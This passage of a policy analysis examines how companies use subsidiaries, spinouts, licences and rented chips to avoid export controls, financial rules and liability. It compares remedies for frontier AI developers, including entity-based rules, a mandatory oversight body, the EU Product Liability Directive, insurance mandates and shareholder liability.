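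The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends it through January 10, 2027. On the same day, China announced that it would suspend its own controls on 16 US entities for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). As of early December 2026, the Affiliates Rule is still law but has no effect, and it will take effect again in January unless BIS acts again.

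During the suspension, listed companies' subsidiaries can again buy many goods that their parents cannot. The suspension matters less for advanced chips, because the headquarters requirement still covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

Trade diplomacy may also have slowed enforcement. ABC News reports that the Treasury secretary accused the Commerce Department of waiting too long to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

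### The data-center rule

The November 2026 rule applies to rented computing power. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to a company from an embargoed country or Macau. BIS decides applications case by case.

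The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip when it came out in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would need about a year to carry out 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 in California's law. The threshold should therefore cover any data center large enough to train a leading model for a Chinese company.

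An operator cannot avoid the remote-access rule just by dividing its chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers count together if a network lets them share work as a unified whole. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could run trained models for its users.

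The rule also applies when a data center changes customers. Suppose an operator in Brazil buys 5,000 chips for local banks, loses the contract and offers the chips to a Chinese lab. The operator needs a license before it can serve the lab, even if it bought the chips secondhand and never dealt with the original exporter. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

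The rule uses the 2023 test, which treats a customer as based where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Chinese lab therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. Renting through a reseller doesn't work either, because the rule covers indirect access. Data centers and chip exporters must also check for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the embargoed countries.

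The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers or social media users see. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. But the same chips can train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exception has to know both who its customer is and what the customer is running.

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The exemption does not cover the data-center requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a license to rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese lab.

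### Owning the data center or using it

The table leaves out the separate license requirement for the five countries and assumes that the Affiliates Rule is back in force. In each case the lab itself is not on the Entity List.

| Arrangement | Affiliates Rule | Data-center rule |
|---|---|---|
| Listed companies own 50% of a data center that serves only Malaysian hospitals | Covered | Not covered |
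| A data center with no Chinese owners rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese lab | Not covered | Covered |
| The lab rents the same chips through its Singapore subsidiary | Not covered | Covered |
| The lab moves its headquarters and parent company to Singapore but keeps its Chinese investors | Not covered | Depends on where officials think it is really based |

If the aim is to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, a test based on who receives that power works better. It covers the rental deal that an ownership test misses, and it doesn't restrict the hospitals. Bank regulators made a similar change when they stopped relying on the wording of guarantees and looked at a bank's actual exposure. An ownership test works better for goods that a buyer could pass on to its listed parent, since the seller usually can't track them after delivery.

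Under the data-center rule, ownership still matters, but the test applies to the customer rather than the data center. The last case in the table shows how a customer might respond. *Chinese firms tap Singapore-Malaysia model to shed 'Made in China' label* (Shu, 2026) reports that more Chinese technology companies are setting up corporate entities in Singapore and factories in Malaysia. That trend concerns manufacturing, and a subsidiary alone would not pass the headquarters test, but a company that actually moved its management and parent company might.

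Enforcement is also harder because a customer's use of a data center can change in a day and the operator may be a foreign company with no presence in the United States. BIS can threaten such an operator mainly with the loss of future chips. It has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

### Costs for exporters and early effects

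Exporters' main complaint about the Affiliates Rule is that they have to trace owners. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* calls the duty to investigate "eye-popping". Private companies in many countries do not publish their shareholders, and in the example above the answer depended on an 11% stake in a company one step removed from the buyer. A seller that cannot get the figures must either apply for a license it will probably not receive or give up a sale that may have been lawful. BIS has not yet considered the public comments on the rule.

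These costs are real, but the Treasury has long used the same 50% test for sanctions, so many large exporters should already have ways to trace owners. Small exporters have more reason to object. Without a duty to investigate, however, a seller has a financial reason not to ask who owns a buyer.

Data-center operators have a different objection. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could reasonably object if BIS now treated those rentals as violations. The firm also suggests that operators comment on the threshold and the rule for linked data centers before the comment period closes on January 19, 2027.

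It is too early to measure the effect on Chinese labs, since existing services can continue until February. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips. This is a worst-case forecast, and BIS may still grant some licenses. Chinese companies may also be able to buy some American chips directly. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell them chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, under strict conditions that include remote-access safeguards, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*.

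## Rules that close the gaps, compared across the cases

Regulators and courts tried a different fix in almost every case, usually after the harm or the deal had happened. The table's third column shows legal effect, regardless of motive.

| Case | Route | Legal line avoided | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank conduits | Vehicle run by contract, with a liquidity guarantee | Capital rule for loans on a bank's books | Broader accounting test, with a power to override it | Banks had to hold capital against conduit assets |
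| Bank swaps | Foreign affiliate without a parent's guarantee | US swap rules | Test for large foreign subsidiaries | All five banks fell under an exception |
| NECC | Pharmacy license | Definition of a drug manufacturer | Voluntary federal registration | 73 facilities after five years |
| Johnson & Johnson | New subsidiary for talc claims, then bankruptcy | Ordinary lawsuits | Courts applied existing bankruptcy law | Three dismissals |
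| xAI | Possible separate subsidiary of SpaceX | SpaceX's liability for xAI's debts | None | Untested |
| OpenAI's 2024 plan | Separating the business from the charity | Attorneys general's supervision | Negotiated terms | The nonprofit kept control |
| Google and Character.AI | Independent start-up | Liability as a parent | Claims over Google's own conduct | Settlement before trial |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Licence and hiring | Merger notification | Review based on substance | Clearance, in Brazil after two years |
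| Microsoft and OpenAI | Minority stake and contracts | UK test for control | None | No power to review |
| LAION | Nonprofit that collects data | Copyright opt-outs | Limit on companies' influence over research bodies | Two wins for LAION, with an appeal pending |
| Chinese AI labs | Foreign subsidiaries and rented chips | Export license | Tests based on headquarters and use | Too early to tell |

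Most of these businesses were able to change their legal position while operating much as before, because the law depended on something easy to change, such as a sentence in a swap contract or the country where a chip was installed. Charity status was much harder to leave, because OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general.

Surprisingly few of the structures moved risk to a company that could not pay. Character.AI is the clearest example of a poor company with a dangerous product, but Google did not own it. LTL, Johnson & Johnson's first talc subsidiary, had access to more money than it was likely to owe. The conduits left nearly all the risk with the banks and reduced only the capital they held against it.

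More often, a structure put an activity outside a legal definition, as with the swaps, Inflection and the rented chips. A structure could also change who had oversight. NECC's license left its oversight mainly to a state pharmacy board, Johnson & Johnson tried to move the claims against it to a bankruptcy court, and OpenAI's plan would have ended most of the authority the attorneys general had over its business.

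A rule has to address the specific problem that the organizational structure caused. Compulsory insurance would not have helped the FDA find out what NECC was doing, and Character.AI would have had no more money if it had been better inspected.

### Adding up affiliates

California and New York already add up the revenue of companies under common control. A similar affiliate rule for swaps would have covered the banks' London affiliates whether or not a parent guaranteed their trades.

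A rule based on an ownership threshold takes little work to follow when a group already prepares consolidated accounts. It takes more work when a seller has to trace a customer's owners, as under the suspended export rule. Companies can avoid such a rule by selling just enough shares to fall below the threshold and keeping their influence through contracts.

Counting affiliates' revenue also has a limited effect inside a group. Including SpaceX's revenue could make xAI a large developer, but it would not make SpaceX pay xAI's fines. The rule would not affect Google and Character.AI or Microsoft and Inflection, because neither pair was under common control.

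### Regulating the developer instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the broadest case for rules based on companies. It would apply frontier AI rules to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is illustrative. Unlike SB 53's revenue test, this trigger would fully cover a lab with $2 billion from investors and no sales, once it spent enough of the money.

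Critics of training-compute thresholds mainly argue that compute is a poor guide to a model's danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations, yet it beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. Models can also improve when given more computing power for each question, which a training threshold does not count. Officials would also have to settle awkward questions, such as whether to count the computing used to generate artificial training data or to repeat a failed run.

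Some dangers come from a developer's conduct rather than from its models, such as failing to protect a powerful algorithm from foreign spies or quietly abolishing an internal safeguard. Rules for the company can cover such conduct, and the company is also a more stable target for regulation than a model. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, called the corporate entity a concept "unlikely to go out of fashion so rapidly".

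Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail. They contrast this with medicines, which US law regulates product by product because what a maker does after shipping a drug rarely makes it more dangerous. But the duties for making a drug also depended on the type of firm, and NECC, which made dangerous injections, was outside the main rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a version of this objection. They write that entity-based rules may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for those developers.

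They also consider whether developers could avoid regulation through "corporate engineering", dividing research spending among several companies so that none exceeds the threshold. They reply that the law already has tools for this, such as veil piercing and banking law's common control tests. Bankruptcy courts can also pool the assets and debts of related companies, and labor law's integrated enterprise test treats closely connected companies as one employer.

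Evasion is expected to be especially obvious in AI because so few companies are at the frontier. This expectation is reasonable for a group that splits its research among its own subsidiaries. A common control test would add the subsidiaries' spending back together. Veil piercing would be less useful because it is difficult to win and concerns debts.

These tools depend largely on common ownership or control, which spinouts and licences usually lack. Character.AI's computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024, or about $166 million a year, far below $1 billion. Google's spending would have counted toward the total only if Google controlled the start-up. Control is also not always obvious. The CMA took about 15 months to decide that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, even though OpenAI was probably the most closely watched AI company in the world.

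Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention "related entities acting in concert" in their conclusion, and New York's definition of a person already covers groups acting in concert. This wording could cover two independent firms that agree to divide a training run. It fits the Character.AI case poorly, since Google had encouraged the founders to stay.

Another option is to regulate dependence directly. Vaithyanathan describes proposals to bring cloud providers and foundation models under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties in advance on designated "gatekeeper" companies, and to bar cloud providers from competing in foundation models. Regulators could apply such rules without proving that Microsoft controls OpenAI. But a ban would hurt start-ups, which get much of their money and computing power from cloud providers.

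### Supervising the group

No country yet gives its AI regulator consolidated supervision of a developer's whole group. The nearest detailed proposal, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), is modeled on FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers under government supervision. All frontier developers would have to join a similar body. Its examiners would audit them from data selection to monitoring after release, and would also test models used only internally.

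A single mandatory body would prevent what happened at AIG, where owning a small savings bank determined who supervised a huge derivatives business. A developer also couldn't leave the body's supervision by giving up charity status, as OpenAI could have left supervision by the attorneys general under its 2024 plan. But Thomas's proposal concerns developers, so the body would also need power to examine SpaceX in order to supervise xAI's group.

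The proposal would be expensive, since Thomas suggests about $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay. The money would come from a charge on computing providers, who would pass the cost on to everyone who uses their chips. Companies would find it hard to avoid the charge by changing their legal structure, because a spinout needs chips as much as a subsidiary does.

Existing developers might use the body to burden competitors. Thomas would therefore give independent members a majority on its board and let the government supervisor decide who has to join. The supervisor could also designate individual firms "plainly structured to evade the rules". This power might cover a shell company, but a spinout with its own investors and products could argue strongly that evasion was not plainly its purpose.

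### Duties that follow the model

If duties follow the model, whoever receives it must meet them. The June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act included such a clause for complete transfers. Thomas's membership rule would have a similar effect because it covers any entity "maintaining" a model above 10^26 operations, whoever trained it. That would close the gap in SB 53 for buyers of a bankrupt developer's frontier model.

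For foreign models with downloadable weights, Thomas would put the duty on the US company that deploys them. The company could use only models on a government register, and would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened their safeguards.

This design is useful for sales, open models and transfers within a group. The new US export rule for data centers works similarly for computing power. The main drawback is that a recipient may be unable to meet some legal requirements, such as describing the training data, so some duties have to stay with the original developer.

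The design fails if the staff move instead of the model, as in Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Distillation is also difficult to cover, because a rule that included every student model would apply to far more companies, many of which would know little about the original model.

### A sponsor's non-delegable duty

A sponsor would be the company that commissions and pays for a training run. Under a non-delegable duty, it could hire others to train and test the model but would still be responsible if they did the work badly. This duty would be stricter than the US clinical-trial rule, which lets a drug sponsor transfer its obligations in writing. The EU AI Act already takes part of this approach, since a company that commissions a model can count as its provider.

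The duty would have changed Allied Chemical's position if Life Sciences made Kepone on its behalf. In AI, it would cover a large company that hires a small lab or a university to train a frontier model. It would probably not cover Google's relationship with Character.AI, because lending money and renting out chips are different from commissioning a product.

To enforce the rule, officials need to know the sponsor's name before the work starts. Drug regulators get it from the application to run a trial. New York's ownership filing could serve the same purpose if developers had to name who commissioned the work and smaller developers had to file too.

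Sponsors would have to check their contractors' work, and some would stop using outside specialists. Brooks's study of oil companies suggests that firms bring work in-house when contracting out no longer protects them. Losing outside specialists may be acceptable when the work is dangerous. A company could avoid the duty by investing in a lab without ordering anything, then licensing the model once it was finished. Regulators would then have to decide whether an early promise to buy a licence amounted to a commission.

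### Joint liability and anti-avoidance clauses

SB 1047 would have made affiliates jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability. A similar rule for injury claims could help someone harmed by a subsidiary of SpaceX or Google that had too little money to pay damages. Such a rule would not have changed Character.AI's case, because the clause covered only affiliates.

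The main obstacle is proving purpose, but other authorities have managed without that proof. Brazil looked at the economic logic of the Inflection deal, and US banking agencies can look at a bank's actual risk. An AI law could also avoid requiring proof of purpose by making affiliates jointly liable whenever they help run a frontier model and its operator cannot pay.

A test based on effect is easier to prove but would catch more ordinary subsidiaries, so lenders and investors would be less sure which debts a company might owe. Regulators could reduce this uncertainty by ruling on structures in advance, as tax authorities sometimes do. Even then, a company could stay outside the clause by giving up control while keeping a licence and a right to future profits.

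### The EU's chain of liable persons

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes several companies in a supply chain liable whether or not they belong to the same group. It covers products that reach the EU market, or enter service there, from December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

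The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product. Its recitals, which introduce and explain the articles, state that this includes software used through the cloud and that an AI system's provider should count as its manufacturer. They also state that information is not a product, so courts may still disagree about harm from a chatbot's words, as the parties did in Garcia's case.

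Suppose a US start-up sells software for insulin pumps in France. It runs on another US company's model, and a defect in the model gives a patient an overdose. The patient can look for a defendant in this order, although several may be liable at once:

1. The start-up is liable as the manufacturer of the software.
2. The model's developer is liable as the maker of a defective component, if the start-up integrated the model or agreed to its integration.
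3. Since both companies are outside the EU, the importer is also liable, along with any representative in the EU whom the manufacturer has authorized in writing.
4. If there is no importer or representative in the EU, a company that handles at least two of storage, packaging, addressing and dispatch is liable. A purely digital product may have no such company.
5. If the patient cannot identify any of these in the EU, a distributor becomes liable if it does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request. Some online marketplaces have the same duty.

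The patient can recover the whole loss from any liable company, and no company can exclude the claim by contract. If the patient shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume a defect unless the defendant disproves it. These disclosure rules would have helped determine where Character.AI's code came from in Garcia's case.

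Under this directive, Google would be liable for a defective model it had supplied as a component, even if it did not know of the defect. Having employed the founders would not by itself make it liable. A cloud service might count as a component if the product could not work without it, but Google would not be liable for chips that worked properly.

A parent company is not liable just because it owns the manufacturer, but it counts as a manufacturer itself if it had the product designed or put its own name on it. A group can therefore protect the parent by having a subsidiary develop and sell the model under a separate brand. The directive is stricter about a small exception for software suppliers, which lets a product's manufacturer agree not to recover its costs from a small company that supplied defective software. The supplier must include its linked and partner enterprises when measuring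 its size.

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the recitals, a nonprofit's free software normally qualifies for this exemption, and publishing it in an open repository does not by itself put it on the market. The supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price, or if it takes users' personal data in return and uses the data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

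If a company builds a nonprofit's free model into a commercial product, the company, not the nonprofit, is liable for the model's defects. This prevents companies from shifting liability to an open-source developer. But someone who downloads the free model and runs it at home may have no commercial manufacturer to sue. The company that built a product may also be a start-up with no money to compensate a victim, while the model's developer has plenty.

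The directive covers only harm to people, their non-business property and their non-business data. A business cannot claim under it for a cyberattack, and no one can claim for a purely financial loss. It also does not require companies in the chain to carry insurance. If all of them are insolvent, member states may pay victims from a compensation fund, but they do not have to.

### Insurance and parent guarantees

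A guarantee or insurance policy can give victims someone to collect from when the company that harmed them cannot pay, and it can also change the company's incentives. In the earlier example, a $20 million precaution halves a 1% yearly risk. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts the firm's expected liability by 0.5% of the amount victims could recover, so it is worth its cost only if they could recover at least $4 billion.

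| Money added to the subsidiary's $200 million | Total recoverable | Yearly saving from the precaution | Net result of taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $1 million | Loss of $19 million |
| $300 million of insurance | $500 million | $2.5 million | Loss of $17.5 million |
| $2 billion of insurance | $2.2 billion | $11 million | Loss of $9 million |
| $3.8 billion parent guarantee | $4 billion | $20 million | Breaks even |
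| $9.8 billion parent guarantee | $10 billion | $50 million | Gain of $30 million |

The insurance rows assume that the insurer charges a fair price and lowers it when the subsidiary takes the precaution. Otherwise insurance pays victims without making anyone more careful. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers often cannot see which AI models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist.

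Developers seem to have far less cover than the example requires. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insured emerging AI risks for as much as $300 million, though accounts of the figure differed. In its October 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic warns that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Solove (2026), in *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King*, quotes the passage and calls it outrageous that the law lets a company proceed on these terms. Anthropic also says in the filing that its present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

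Companies write such warnings broadly, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the passage is not an estimate of what insurers could pay. But Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the limit for one company at about $20 billion, based on the largest combinations of policies in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The $4 billion in the example is well below that. But insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the amount covered. At those prices, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with an expected payout of $3 million in the example.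 Trout expects that developers would find no cover much above $500 million.

Trout would still require the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for specified catastrophes. To make this insurance available, governments would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers, and threaten to make insurers offer joint cover if the developers did not. US nuclear operators have a mutual, and a separate specialist insurer employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts its prices based on what the inspectors find. An AI insurer that worked this way could address much of the problem CSIS describes.

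In the example, $2 billion of insurance would make the precaution worthwhile under negligence but not under strict liability. Trout still prefers strict liability, partly because a dominant insurer under a negligence rule could profit from keeping the industry's standard of care low.

A company's legal structure could also undermine the mandate. Large companies often own a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent's group. Trout expects that if captives satisfied the mandate, the largest AI companies would insure themselves and no outsider would check their precautions. A poorly funded captive might also be unable to pay victims when its parent can't. Trout would therefore exclude captives and accept only insurers with a high credit rating.

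Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which may have a commercial interest in more insurance, but Trout does not exaggerate the judgment-proof problem. Trout finds that Google and Microsoft could easily pay $20 billion, that many start-ups could not, and that the race for market share probably distorts safety decisions more than the judgment-proof problem does. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash.

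The paper treats xAI as safer partly because Musk is so rich, but limited liability protects Musk's fortune and SpaceX's assets unless one of them has promised to pay. Trout's figure for Anthropic, about $2 billion in annualized revenue, is also out of date. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) links to the company's first-half results for 2026, which show revenue of $16.3 billion and a loss of $80.7 billion. Revenue on that scale makes it easier to raise money after a disaster, but the loss is a reason for caution.

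A parent guarantee is cheaper than insurance if the group already has the money, and the parent is well placed to insist on precautions. It would solve the problem of an xAI subsidiary with little money of its own. The law would have to require the guarantee, since US banks deleted theirs when it became inconvenient. It would also have to bind the ultimate parent, because in Johnson & Johnson's second bankruptcy attempt the promise of money came from a company lower in the group.

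A parent company's guarantee also exposes the rest of the group to the AI business's losses, which removes one of the usual reasons for setting up separate companies. It cannot help with an independent spinout, which has no parent. Insurance could help, but only if an insurer would cover the spinout. A strict insurance mandate might therefore stop start-ups from developing frontier models, the kind of exclusion Shavell warned about in 2005.

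### Wider shareholder liability

Hansmann and Kraakman proposed a more radical remedy in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). If a company could not pay the people it had injured, its shareholders would pay the rest in proportion to their stakes. Limited liability would remain for debts to lenders and suppliers, who can protect themselves when they agree to a deal.

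If OpenAI caused harm that exceeded its assets by $10 billion, and its shareholders had to cover the excess in proportion to their October 2025 stakes, Microsoft would owe $2.7 billion, the OpenAI Foundation $2.6 billion, and employees and other investors the remaining $4.7 billion. No court would have to decide whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. But the Foundation would have to pay from money dedicated to its charitable mission.

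The parent of a wholly owned subsidiary would owe the whole shortfall. Akey and Appel's findings on factory pollution are indirect evidence that this liability would improve safety.

The law professor Joseph Grundfest objected in 1992 that capital markets would defeat the rule, because shares in dangerous companies would move to investors whom courts could not easily reach or who had little to lose. Janet Cooper Alexander, also a law professor, objected on procedural grounds the same year, arguing that courts in one state may have no power over shareholders in another and that collecting small sums from thousands of people is slow and expensive.

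Both objections are strong for a company with publicly traded shares, which OpenAI and Anthropic plan to become. They are much weaker for a subsidiary with one corporate owner, because the claimant knows whom to sue and the owner usually has assets. A law could therefore apply the rule only to corporate shareholders with large stakes. Investors might respond by replacing shares with loans, licences and computing contracts. Google's convertible note in Character.AI was a loan until Google chose to exchange it for shares, so Google would have owed nothing under this rule while it held the note.
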